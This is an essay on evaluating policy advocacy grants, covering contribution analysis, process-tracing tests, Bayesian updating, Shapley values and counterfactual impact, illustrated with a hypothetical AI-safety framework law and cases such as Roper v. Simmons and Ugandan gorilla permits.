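The main criticism of contribution analysis is that it tends to confirm the story it starts with, which in most evaluations is the grantee's. Dybdal and colleagues liken Mayne's way of assessing the theory to a lawyer building a prosecution case. In court a defence lawyer challenges that case, but contribution analysis leaves the challenge to the evaluator who built it.

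The Danish evaluations show that identifying rival explanations is difficult even for evaluators who attempt it. In one programme, councils could withhold child benefit from parents who failed to follow an order, such as making sure their child went to school. The evaluators wrote down two alternative explanations: that the child's behaviour had nothing to do with parenting, and that money did not guide how parents behaved. But these only contradict the programme's theory, without giving another reason why a child's behaviour might have improved. The evaluators found Mayne's guidance on identifying rivals too vague to apply.

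Limited time makes the imbalance worse. If A's theory and four rival theories each have five links, a thorough evaluator has 25 links to check, only five of which belong to A. Ton and colleagues, including Mayne, acknowledge that evaluators often can't spend as much time on each rival as on the programme under study. An evaluator might spend three months on A's theory and make one phone call to group B. The evaluator will then find far more evidence for A, mainly because they spent more time looking for it.

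The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the review of Dutch-funded lobbying programmes. Its journal version, *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025), scored evaluations on how they dealt with bias, including whether they considered and tried to rule out other causes. Evaluations in the larger funding scheme averaged 17 per cent of the available points, and those in the smaller one 14 per cent. The scores cover other methods as well as contribution analysis, but they show that evaluators of advocacy seldom test rival explanations. Saying that they use contribution analysis does not guarantee that they will. One team stated that it had used the method's principles to explore what other actors contributed, but its report did not discuss those actors.

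Defenders of the method can reply that rival explanations matter less than critics suppose. Causes combine, so proof that group B influenced L would not show that A had no influence, and evaluators should therefore spend most of their effort on the links in A's own theory. This argument is good when the evidence for a link points only to A, as when a distinctive definition appears in the bill three days after A emails it. It is much weaker when the evidence would look the same whether or not A mattered. L's introduction of a bill six weeks after meeting A fits group B's account as well as A's, and only a search for rival explanations turned up the request of 12 January.

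### Remedies and the current standard

Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal (2012), in *Making contribution analysis work*, proposed a procedure called the Relevant Explanation Finder, which makes the evaluator identify influencing factors and alternative explanations and then determine how much influence each one had. Ton and colleagues recommend making a preliminary list when designing the evaluation, so that the evaluator can plan to collect evidence about the rivals from the start. For the framework law, a list might begin like this:

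| Factor | Type | What the evaluator would expect to find if it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's request for a bill | Alternative explanation for the sponsorship | Contact with L before 12 January |
| Another state's law | Alternative explanation for the definition | Similar wording, published before 20 February |
| An accident at an AI company | Influencing factor | Mentions of the accident in L's speeches or staff notes |

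The right-hand column matters most because it commits the evaluator to looking for something specific. Without it, readers can't tell what "we considered group B" involved. In a trial of the procedure on a public health programme in primary schools, the evaluators found it useful but wanted simpler criteria. Ton and colleagues add that in complex or fast-changing settings, many rival explanations emerge only during the research, so the evaluator has to keep adding to the list.

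After five years of using contribution analysis, Delahais and Toulemonde proposed evidence tables, which do a similar job for the links in the theory. For each link, the evaluator records every source, whether it confirms or refutes the claim, and how strong it is. If the table lists no refuting evidence for a link, readers can see that the evaluator may not have looked for any. Delahais and Toulemonde also concluded that their approach was too demanding for them to promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. A funder with a limited budget should therefore choose one or two outcomes that matter, such as the definition, instead of asking about everything A did. Others have added Bayes' theorem to contribution analysis to calculate how much the evidence should change their confidence in a claim.

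Hopkins suggests working backwards from the outcome. The interviewer asks what happened, what might have contributed to it, what caused those factors, and only then what part the grantee or funder played. In one illustration, a country increases its funding for an issue. The evaluator finds that a rival country had already done so, that the rival was about to host a political event on the subject, and that a grantee had published articles supporting the rival as host. The grantee comes up late in the inquiry, as one of several causes. Hopkins's teams also assigned one person at each workshop to be a "bias detector" and challenge colleagues' claims. This adds almost nothing to the cost of an evaluation, but the detector belongs to the same team and has the same client.

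Dart's *Assessing research contribution claims* offers people with no training in evaluation a "what else test" as the minimum check before anyone claims a contribution. A's staff could apply it themselves before sending the funder a report.

The most recent standard is *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026), which the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group published in March after holding workshops with experienced practitioners in 2025. The group wanted a standard partly because an internal assessment had found that its evaluators underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently. Under the guidance, evaluators still follow Mayne's six steps but are expected to repeat them and move between them. In a good application, the evaluator first explains how the change happened and then how the programme contributed to it, much as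 Hopkins advises. The evaluator also involves people with different perspectives, especially when setting out the theory and refining the claims.

The guidance is written for experienced evaluators and has no checklist for grading a finished report. Nielsen and Lemire have proposed tentative standards that come closer to one. Under these, an evaluation should identify the most important rival explanations, give reasons for the links it chose to test, and test both the explanations and the links systematically. Nielsen and Lemire would like leading practitioners to develop the standards into detailed criteria, partly because some evaluations may be contribution analyses in name only.

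Under the World Bank guidance, the evaluator does not test the initial theory as a hypothesis but moves back and forth between theory, evidence and alternative explanations until the theory has become an "explanation of change". This suits advocacy, but a theory adjusted to fit the evidence will fit it whether or not the theory is true, so the fit is poor evidence for the theory. The evaluator can limit the problem by keeping the registered theory and its dated revisions, and by looking for some fresh evidence after the last revision. In A's case, the file would still contain the original claim that A persuaded L to sponsor the bill, next to the drafting office's record of 12 January.

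## How much a piece of evidence should count for a contribution claim

The evaluator of the framework law graded the evidence for each link in A's story as weak or medium, largely by impression. Process tracing, a method political scientists use to explain single events, offers a rule for assigning such grades. The investigator works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it. A piece of evidence supports a claim only to the degree that it is more likely to be found if the claim is true than if it is false.

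By this rule, A's two February meetings with L's policy adviser are weak evidence that A supplied the bill's definition of a "dangerous capability". A's calendar would show the same meetings if the adviser had taken the definition from somewhere else.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In a **hoop test**, the evaluator looks for something that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true. Failing the test makes the claim much less likely to be true, while passing only means it could still be true. For example, A can't have persuaded L to sponsor a bill unless A was in touch with L's office before the office asked for one. The office asked on 12 January, before A's first meeting, so the claim fails. An earlier meeting would have let the claim pass but wouldn't have proved it, because group B had also asked L for a bill by 12 January.

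In a **smoking-gun test**, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain unless the claim were true. Suppose the evaluator finds a message of 23 February in which L's adviser forwards A's email to the drafting lawyer and asks her to use its definition. That would nearly settle where the definition came from. Failing to find such a message would prove little, because the adviser could have dictated the wording over the phone.

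A "doubly decisive" test combines the strengths of both, and a "straw in the wind" has neither. The table uses invented likelihoods and starts from a claim that is as likely to be true as false:

| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the trace turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
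| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In contribution analysis, evaluators use these tests mainly at the stage when they seek additional evidence. TASO advises applying them to rival explanations as well as the programme's own.

Sometimes a failed hoop test shows that the evaluator worded the claim badly. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, describes an evaluation of whether a toolkit for cities in crisis had influenced the resilience strategy of Amman, Jordan. The toolkit came out a month after the strategy. The evaluators then learned that a draft of the toolkit had already been in use, and they changed the claim to say so. The change was reasonable because they could compare the draft with later documents.

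### Bayes' rule

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, introduced a numerical version called contribution tracing, using a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as their example. The evaluator needs three numbers: the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence (the prior), the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, combines them:

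Updated probability = (prior × chance if true) / (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

Suppose an evaluator starts with a prior of 50 per cent that A was the source of the bill's definition, then finds that the clause closely matches wording A had earlier sent to L's office. Drafting lawyers usually rewrite what advocates send them, so the evaluator puts the chance of such a match at only 0.40 if A was the source. If A was not the source, the wording could still match because A and the adviser drew on the same document, and the evaluator puts the chance of a match in that case at 0.05.

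(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.200 / 0.225 = 89%

Now suppose the only evidence is a statement by A's own staff that their work mattered. They would almost certainly say so if it were true (probability 0.95), but they would probably also say so if it were false (0.80).

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 = 54%

The match is much better evidence than the staff's statement, even though it is less likely to occur if the claim is true. The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between its likelihood if the claim is true and its likelihood if the claim is false. That ratio is 8 for the match and about 1.2 for the statement. If the staff instead denied having mattered, their denial would be more informative than their statement. Its likelihoods would be 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false, so the probability of the claim would fall to 20 per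 cent.

Befani also uses 5 per cent as an example of the chance that text would match without influence. Among other ways to express this, Befani suggests imagining 100 similar policy processes in which neither organisation influenced the other, and saying that five would show as much matching text. This is easier to debate than a bare 0.05, though evaluators of advocacy seldom have 100 cases to count.

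A prior of 50 per cent is a convention meant to make the conclusion depend only on the evidence, but it can be too high. If many groups had been sending draft definitions to L's office, a prior of 20 per cent might be fairer, and the same match would then raise the probability to only 67 per cent.

The 89 per cent is also not A's share of the credit. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne say they aim to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, not to measure the impact.

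### How the calculation can go wrong

An evaluator can combine two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose A's email and briefing contain the same definition because A pasted it from one into the other. An evaluator who counts the bill's match with each document separately multiplies 0.40 by 0.40 and 0.05 by 0.05, and gets a probability of 98 per cent. But a bill that matches the email must also match the briefing, so the second match adds no evidence and the probability is still 89 per cent.

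Interviews cause the same problem, though less obviously. If five of A's staff say that A mattered and the evaluator counts each statement separately, the probability rises to 70 per cent, even though the five may have agreed on their account beforehand. Befani points out that staff may have more reason to agree on a positive story when the claim is false, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence.

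For evidence that overlaps only partly, Befani suggests moving the second item's two likelihoods towards each other until the gap between them halves. In one example, two ambiguous items give the claim a probability of 69 per cent if they are independent, about 55 per cent after one adjustment and 49 per cent after two. The halving is a rule of thumb, but the example shows that a modest finding can disappear once the evaluator stops assuming the items are independent.

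An evaluator can also go wrong by choosing the likelihoods after seeing the evidence. After finding a striking match, an evaluator may decide that the chance of a coincidence was 1 per cent rather than 5, which raises the result from 89 to 98 per cent. Befani warns that evaluators tend to underestimate this chance because they forget, or never look for, other documents that the policymaker could have used. Befani therefore advises being more suspicious of low estimates than of high ones when the client wants the claim confirmed. The funder and A could write down the likelihoods for foreseeable evidence when they register their predictions. If something unexpected turns up, the evaluator could ask group B how likely it would have been without A's influence.

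The third error is to treat a missing trace as proof that there was no influence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A persuaded L in a private conversation to reject the trade association's amendment, then finds no written sign of it. If such a conversation would leave no record nine times out of ten, and there would be no record 99 times out of 100 if A had played no part, the probability falls only to 48 per cent. If A would have worked through public letters and hearings instead, its influence would leave no record only about one time in ten, and finding none would cut the probability to 9 per cent. *Qualitative Methods*, a text on policy evaluation, tells evaluators who don't find an expected trace to ask whether they had full access to the records and whether their sources might be hiding something.

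Advocates can abuse this point. If a group explains every missing trace by saying its work was discreet, its claim can't be tested. Evaluators should then keep their confidence in the claim near the prior and report the contribution as "not shown".

### A campaign before the US Supreme Court

In *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, Michael Quinn Patton (2008) reports on an attempt to find out whether advocates had influenced a Supreme Court decision. A court's deliberations are about as private as government decisions get. Several foundations had committed more than $2 million over nine months to a final push before the decision. Patton doesn't name the case, but it was Roper v. Simmons, in which the Court ruled five to four on 1 March 2005 to end the death penalty for juveniles.

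The Atlantic Philanthropies commissioned the evaluation because its staff and board wanted to know whether money spent on judicial advocacy made a discernible difference. Patton used the General Elimination Method, devised by the evaluator Michael Scriven. In this method, an investigator starts with an effect and a possible cause, lists rival causes, and tries to rule out explanations until only the best-supported one is left. The evaluators interviewed 45 people, including the attorneys who had argued each side before the Court. They also examined hundreds of documents, such as legal briefs, the Court's opinions, media coverage and the campaign's confidential files.

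Patton considered two main rival explanations: that the justices had decided entirely on the law and their existing dispositions, and that outside influences other than the final push had mattered more. He found that the preponderance of the evidence supported neither, and concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision.

To their credit, the evaluators interviewed the opposing side. But attorneys know only what they argued and can't say what moved the justices. Patton concedes that until justices or their clerks talk openly about the case, "we are left to speculate". To reject the first rival explanation, Patton could draw on scholarship showing that justices pay attention to the society around them. That scholarship makes it plausible that a campaign could influence the Court, but not that this one did.

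The second rival explanation is also hard to dismiss. Patton himself stresses the five years of groundwork before the case and the decades of organising before that. Conner and Williams, writing for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, also describe the ruling as the culmination of a campaign begun years before. They quote the majority opinion as observing that the United States stood alone in the world on this issue. Even if the final push had made that argument, the overlap would be weak evidence of influence, because the justices could easily have known the fact already.

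Readers can't check how Patton weighed any of this, because the people who ran the campaign agreed with the funders to keep the full report confidential and circulate it only on paper. They had kept a low profile to avoid provoking opponents, and feared that publicity would endanger later work. Key informants, including campaigners, also reviewed and corrected drafts, which helps correct factual errors but gives interested parties influence over the account. The published evidence makes a contribution plausible, but doesn't justify the word "significantly".

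### Gorilla permits in Uganda

In October 2014, the Uganda Wildlife Authority decided to give local communities $10 of the fee for each mountain gorilla tourism permit, up from $5. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network led by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), had asked for exactly this increase. Its research had linked illegal activity in a national park to local resentment over how the benefits of conservation were shared. The case became an early test of contribution tracing. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) presented the method as a transparent and replicable way to assess contribution claims.

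Befani later published the full calculation for the claim that the network had influenced the content of the decision and perhaps its timing. The prior was 50 per cent, and four pieces of evidence bore on the claim:

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes in which people discussed the network's research | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| A letter from the network asking for the increase | 0.50 | 0.15 |
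| No sign of a rival research report with similar conclusions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Board minutes in which a network member championed the change | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 0.1386 and 0.00084. The combined evidence is therefore 165 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 99.4 per cent.

This result depends on treating the four items as independent, for which Befani makes only "a cautious case". A network lobbying hard would tend to produce the discussions, the letter and the speech at the board together, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. If the discussions and the letter add nothing to the minutes, the probability is 95 per cent. The 0.05 reflects Befani's view that the network was very unlikely to propose exactly the change that the board approved unless it had influence. That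 figure may be too low, because advocates often ask for what they sense a board is ready to give, and communities were also pressing for a larger share. Raising it to 0.30, while still leaving out the discussions and the letter, lowers the probability to 75 per cent.

Befani was more guarded in an earlier interview for IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), saying that confidence in some parts of the claim was not very high because the evaluators could not talk to people who might have had stronger evidence. IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda* also discloses that an internal team carried out the evaluation, so IIED was assessing a network that it led.

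In the Amman case, the city's strategy contained about 650 words that seemed to come straight from a brief of recommendations. The evaluators put the chance of this at 1 in 100 if the brief had influenced the strategy and 1 in 100,000 if it had not, which gives a 99.9 per cent probability that it had. But the toolkit could have influenced the strategy by this route only if researchers had used interview questions based on it to produce the brief. The probability that they had was 79 per cent, based mainly on the date someone last opened the files. The full claim depends on every link in this chain, so it can't be more probable than 79 per cent.

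### False precision

The obvious objection to the formal calculation is that it turns people's judgements into a figure, such as 99.4 per cent, that looks like a measurement. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* (Aston and Wadeson, 2023) compares three types of process tracing in development projects and recommends a "middle path". Evaluators would skip the calculation and use the evidence tests with rubrics, which describe in words what each level of support looks like.

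Defenders reply that an evaluator who writes "strong evidence" has made the same judgement about coincidence without revealing it. Befani published the likelihoods behind the Ugandan estimate, so anyone can rework it with different ones, while only a small circle of people could rework Patton's "contributed significantly" in the same way.

Rubrics can also give the same label to claims with very different probabilities. Befani proposes a rubric for evaluators without numbers, in which a claim that passes a smoking-gun test but fails a hoop test is labelled "contradiction". Befani works through two such cases with slightly different likelihoods. The claim ends up with a probability of 50 per cent in one case and 13 per cent in the other, and most people would call the second a rejection.

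People are also poor at weighing evidence unaided. Befani describes an experiment in which participants drew balls from one of two bags, one with 70 per cent red balls and the other with 30 per cent. After drawing eight red and four blue, they put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 70 per cent on average, when the correct answer was 97. The participants knew the proportions in each bag, but an evaluator has to guess the likelihoods, and the formula can't correct a bad guess.

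Reporting ranges answers most of the objection. Befani offers verbal bands, such as "high confidence" for 85 to 95 per cent. Suppose the evaluator puts the probability of finding the matching clause at 0.30 to 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.02 to 0.15 if it is false. Confidence in the claim is then 67 to 96 per cent. For the statement by A's staff, ranges of 0.90 to 0.99 and 0.70 to 0.95 give 49 to 59 per cent. These two results are wide but don't overlap, so the match is better evidence than the statement whichever values the evaluator picks from the ranges. A funder should put a good deal of trust in a comparison like this, but very little in the second digit of any one figure.

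## Whether contribution can replace attribution when many actors push

Even if the evidence proves that group A supplied the bill's definition of a "dangerous capability", the funder can still ask whether A was one of the causes of the law, how much credit A deserves relative to everyone else who worked for it, and what another dollar to A would change.

Contribution analysis is designed to assess whether a group's work helped cause an outcome. Many evaluators and foundations stop there, under the slogan "contribution not attribution". But when several groups push for the same law, funders can learn very little from this about how much credit each group deserves or what another dollar would achieve.

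### Three versions of the framework law

A simplified version of the story with no uncertainty shows why. Each actor either pushes for the law or doesn't, and everyone knows which combinations of actors are enough to pass it.

Suppose three equally influential groups, A, B and C, campaign for a law, and any two of them are enough to get it passed. Without A, the other two would still have won, so A's counterfactual effect is zero. The same is true of B and C. The three effects add up to zero, although the law would not have passed if none of the groups had campaigned. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Neither made a counterfactual difference, because the other would have invented it anyway.

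In a case of joint necessity, a bill fails if any one of three groups is missing. Group A writes the text, B rouses the public and C brings in business support. Each group's counterfactual effect is the whole law, so their three claims add up to 300 per cent.

**The law needs L and either A or B, and all three push for it.** L's effect is the whole law, because nothing passes without the committee chair. A and B each have zero effect, because the law would still pass if either one dropped out.

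In every version, A was a cause of the law in Mayne's sense, because it was a necessary part of some causal package that was enough to pass the bill. So "A contributed" is true whether or not the bill would have passed without A.

Good evidence about average effects doesn't settle what happened in a single case either. An experiment might assign campaigns like A's to states at random and find that they raise the share of states that pass a law from 40 to 50 per cent. Of 100 states with a campaign, 50 would pass the law. If campaigns never backfire, 40 of those would have passed it anyway, so the campaign was decisive in ten of the 50. If campaigns sometimes sink bills that would otherwise have passed, it was decisive in more than ten, and possibly in all 50. Humphreys (2022) argues more generally that even the best evidence about effects in a population usually can't determine the probability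 that a cause was responsible in one case.

### Two ways to divide the credit

The **Shapley value**, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for sharing out a joint result. Imagine the actors joining the campaign one at a time. Credit each with whatever their arrival adds, then average over every possible order of arrival. When the law needs L and either A or B, there are six orders:

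| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the law pass |
|---|---|
| A, B, L | L |
| A, L, B | L |
| B, A, L | L |
| B, L, A | L |
| L, A, B | A |
| L, B, A | B |

L is decisive in four orders out of six, and A and B in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for L and 1/6 each for A and B. In general, with n actors, the value for actor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

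The sum runs over every set S of actors that excludes i, |S| is the number of actors in S, and v(S) is what S could achieve by itself (here 1 if a law passes and 0 if not).

The rule is appealing because it is the only one that meets a few reasonable requirements. The shares must add up to the total. Interchangeable actors must get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything must get none. An actor's share of two separate results taken together must equal the sum of its shares of each. Nobody can gain credit by holding back and joining last.

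The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a different measure, the **degree of responsibility**, in *Responsibility and Blame*. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the actor. An actor who was not a cause gets zero. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote already matters, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

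In the version with the committee chair, L's degree of responsibility is 1. A's support would matter only if B dropped out, which is one change, so A's degree is 1/2, and so is B's. The three degrees add up to 2, so they can't be shares of the credit for a single law.

| What the law needs | Counterfactual effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B and C | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
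| All of A, B and C | 1 each | 1/3 each | 1 each |
| L, and either A or B | L 1, A and B 0 | L 2/3, A and B 1/6 | L 1, A and B 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility seems to come closer to how people assign credit. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment in which teams played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted participants' judgements of team members better than a simple counterfactual did. So a board member who feels that B deserves some credit, although the law would have passed without B, is judging much as other people do.

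Chockler and Halpern also account for uncertainty with a "degree of blame", the responsibility an actor could expect to bear given what it knew before acting. The measure applies to good outcomes too. If A thought, when it began its campaign, that there was an even chance B would also campaign, A's degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75.

Both measures still require the evaluator to judge what would have happened without particular actors. To calculate Shapley values for three actors, she has to judge whether the law would have passed under each of eight combinations of them. With ten actors, there are 1,024 combinations. An evaluator who couldn't establish what would have happened without A can't judge the other combinations either, unless the politics is as simple as in these examples.

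The results also depend on who counts as an actor. Suppose she treats L and L's policy adviser as two actors, both essential. A's Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although the campaign is the same. Sempere found the same problem in an invented case where a charity's reminders lead more people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity's cost per vaccination, in Shapley terms, is $0.40 if the government counts as one actor and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies.

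Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, doubted that the relative importance of causes can be quantified. He suggested that evaluators first decide what they mean by importance, which could be perceived influence, the role each factor played, the money spent or the size of the obstacle overcome. These measures can give opposite rankings. For example, actor B may have spent five times as much as actor A, while A solved a drafting problem that was holding up a bill.

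### What the money changes

Even a fair share of credit for the law says nothing about whether A needed this funder. Suppose A's work raised the bill's chance of passing from 40 to 50 per cent. Suppose also that if this funder had refused, there was a 70 per cent chance that other donors would have supplied the same $1 million. The grant made a difference only in the remaining 30 per cent of cases:

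(50% − 40%) × (1 − 70%) = 3 percentage points

A's campaign cost $10 million per expected law, but the figure for the grant was about $33 million. Both figures describe the same campaign, and a funder that quotes the first as its own result overstates what it achieved by a factor of more than three.

The grant's total effect also depends on how other donors spend the money they no longer need to give A. Suppose their next choice would do half as much good as A's campaign. In the 70 per cent of cases where the grant displaces them, the freed money would do good equivalent to five percentage points, so the grant's total effect is 3 + 0.7 × 5, or 6.5 points. If they would spend the money on something useless, the total stays at three points.

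The past is also a poor guide to the next bill, because a cause's strength depends on the conditions around it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes diseases as the product of several component causes acting together, and shows that the strength of any one depends on how common the others are. In the version with the committee chair, A's effect would rise from zero to the whole law if B closed down. If L lost the next election to someone hostile, A's effect would be zero however skilful A was.

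Hindsight can also make a useful group look redundant. Suppose L will sponsor a bill if either A or B makes a convincing case, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of success is 96 per cent with both groups and 80 per cent with B alone, so funding A adds 16 percentage points. Yet 64 per cent of the time both groups make a convincing case, and an evaluator looking back would find that A had no effect. A was a backup in case B failed, and a funder that cut every group found redundant after a win would lose that protection.

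Funders who decide separately face a worse danger. In the version where any two of the three groups are enough, suppose each group has its own funder. Each funder could correctly conclude that its money made no difference and withdraw, but if all three did so, there would be no campaign. The funders need to consider together which groups to support, because they can't work that out by evaluating a single grant.

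### The case for settling for contribution

Mayne's own claims were more modest than the slogan. In *Making causal claims*, Mayne (2012) used "making a difference" to mean only that an intervention was a necessary part of a causal package. This is narrower than what most funders would understand by the phrase. If three groups push for a law and any two are enough to pass it, group A is a necessary part of the package of A and B, but the law would still pass without A because B and C are enough.

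Mayne (2019) argued in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* that external causes play only a limited role in judging whether an intervention contributed. Even where that holds, an external cause may be the most important information a funder has when deciding on the next grant.

This position rests on the idea that a cause can be something that actively produces an effect. *Models of Causality and Causal Inference* (2022) explains that on this view the evaluator studies a causal chain and needs detailed information about how the change came about. Befani and Mayne leave the size of the net effect to other approaches. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) traces how Mayne changed his mind over the years about whether contribution analysis could, or should, address counterfactual questions.

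Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, goes further, proposing that people commissioning evaluations use "find and replace" to change "impact evaluation" to "contribution analysis" in their terms of reference. Ton cites a large Dutch programme that funded advocacy. According to Jelmer Kamstra, who spoke about its evaluation, most grantees chose the safe option of reporting numbers, such as how many laws had changed or publications they had produced. Kamstra would rather have read how their strategies had evolved, which would have helped design the programme's next phase.

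The example is a good argument against counting laws, but counting laws is different from estimating anyone's net effect. The grantees could have told Kamstra both how their strategies evolved and how likely each law was to pass without them.

In an earlier paper with Mayne and others, Ton was more sympathetic to funders who want a number. Ton and colleagues discuss CDC, the British government's development finance institution, which tries to draw private investment into poorer countries. Private investors often come only if another public lender also takes part. CDC and the other lender could each claim all the investment, or neither could claim any. If each claims all of it, a government that funds both and adds up their reports counts the same money twice. Ton and colleagues call the demand for a figure legitimate, since ministries answer to parliament, but they think no figure is possible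 when the actors have an effect only in combination.

In other cases they think an evaluator can give a plausible range. Evaluators of a programme supporting private firms in Ethiopia surveyed firms, checked the programme's role through case studies and fed the results into a model of the national economy, which gave a low and a high estimate of the jobs created. But that programme involved many firms, some with support and some without, while an advocacy evaluator usually has only one legislature and one vote to study.

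Lynn, Stachowiak and Coffman (2024), writing from within American philanthropy, make a different complaint in *Lost Causal*. They accept contribution as the right standard for complex work but worry that evaluators rarely meet it. Foundations commission rich descriptions of what grantees did and what then changed, and the evaluators assume that one led to the other. They write that interviewing many kinds of people and describing the context doesn't make a study causal. The evaluator has to collect data from several sources on each specific causal link, analyse it for evidence of causation and go over the interpretation with the people closest to the events.

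Their best example concerns Brazilian winemakers who sought an official geographical designation for their wine in the hope of earning more. They got it, and their sales and margins rose. A causal analysis found that their income had risen because the effort led producers to learn from one another and become more professional, which improved the wine. A descriptive report would have credited the designation itself. A funder who had copied the designation elsewhere without the learning would probably have been disappointed.

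Lynn and colleagues regard attribution as difficult or impossible in such settings, and they are right that nobody can establish it definitively. But a funder that renews A's grant is betting that the money will change something, so it has already guessed at the counterfactual. If the funder writes that guess down, other people can at least argue with it.

### Counterfactual impact and Sempere's alternative

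Funders influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, usually ask for a guess at what would happen without their grant. Coefficient Giving's "marginalist" approach requires this guess, as do forecasts that compare outcomes with and without a grant. The same reasoning can lead a funder to refuse an excellent group because other donors will fund it.

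Sempere thinks this reasoning goes wrong when donors cooperate. In one example, 20 people can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual effect on the joint project is 100, so people who maximise their own counterfactual impact choose it and produce 100 units in total. Shapley values split those 100 units equally, giving each person only five, so people who maximise their Shapley value work separately and produce 200. Sempere offers an informal proof that if donors each maximise Shapley value per dollar, their combined spending will be optimal.

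*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on how altruists should share credit, supports the argument and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for counterfactual reasoning in cooperative settings.

Critics reply that the Shapley value gives bad advice whenever other people's decisions are already fixed. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can support a project that saves three lives but is 99.9 per cent certain to get the money from someone else, or a project that saves one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation splits the three lives between the two willing donors and credits each with 1.5, so the first project looks better. But giving to the first project would save 0.003 lives on average, while giving to the second would save one.

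Sempere's own example can be used against Shapley values in the same way. If 19 people have irrevocably committed to the joint project, the twentieth should join, because staying out would lose 100 units to gain ten. Someone maximising Shapley value would stay out. If all 20 can still coordinate, ordinary counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer, because they can treat themselves as a single actor and compare the 100 units from the joint project with the 200 they would produce separately.

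These replies are persuasive about where to give. They leave the Shapley value with a narrower use, dividing credit afterward among people who worked together. Sempere describes the post's mood as "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship" and has no good answer to whether the exercise is bean counting.

### Accountability, learning and the next grant

A well-tested contribution claim is usually enough to hold A accountable for the $1 million. Demanding a counterfactual effect as well would be unfair, because when any two groups are enough, A would score zero just because B and C had also done their jobs.

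A funder needs more than contribution claims when it adds up results for its own board. If it paid A, B and C and each reports contributing to the same law, the total is still one law. Money that a grant attracts from other donors can also be double-counted. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity commits $1 million to bednets, which draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. Measured by counterfactual effect, the charity can claim $1.2 million of benefit and the foundation $400,000, for a total of $1.6 million from a $1.4 million programme. A funder can avoid this by counting each result once and naming everyone who helped, or by using Shapley shares of $1.1 million and $300,000. The Shapley shares add up to $1.4 million only if the total includes what the foundation's money is worth on its own, and the board should see which actors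 the calculation included.

Those bednet shares depend heavily on such choices. The shares of 1.1 and 0.3 add up to 1.4, but a third essential partner would reduce both. For most boards, a list of results that names the other contributors will be clearer.

For learning, it is generally more useful to ask about contribution than attribution. A's staff can use the finding that the bill included a definition a court could apply but nothing from a long briefing. A figure of three percentage points wouldn't help them decide what to write next. Kane and Levine therefore add a seventh step to Mayne's six, in which advocates use the findings to review and improve their work. The evaluator should still ask who would have done A's work if A hadn't. If B had a workable definition ready to send, A learns that its lawyers could have spent February on something else.

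A tested claim that A contributed to the last law is useful evidence that A is competent, but a funder choosing the next grant also has to estimate how much A would change the odds of the next bill given who else is working on it, how likely other donors are to pay, and what all of this money would otherwise achieve. Realistic estimates will have wide ranges. If A would add between two and ten percentage points, and the chance of other funding is between 40 and 90 per cent, the grant adds between 0.2 and six points, at a cost of $17 million to $500 million per expected law.

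Much of that range comes from uncertainty about whether other donors would pay, which is the easiest part to reduce because the funder can ask them. If they say they will not, the range narrows to two to ten percentage points, and the cost per expected law to $10 million to $50 million.

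## Retrospective reviews of AI safety grants

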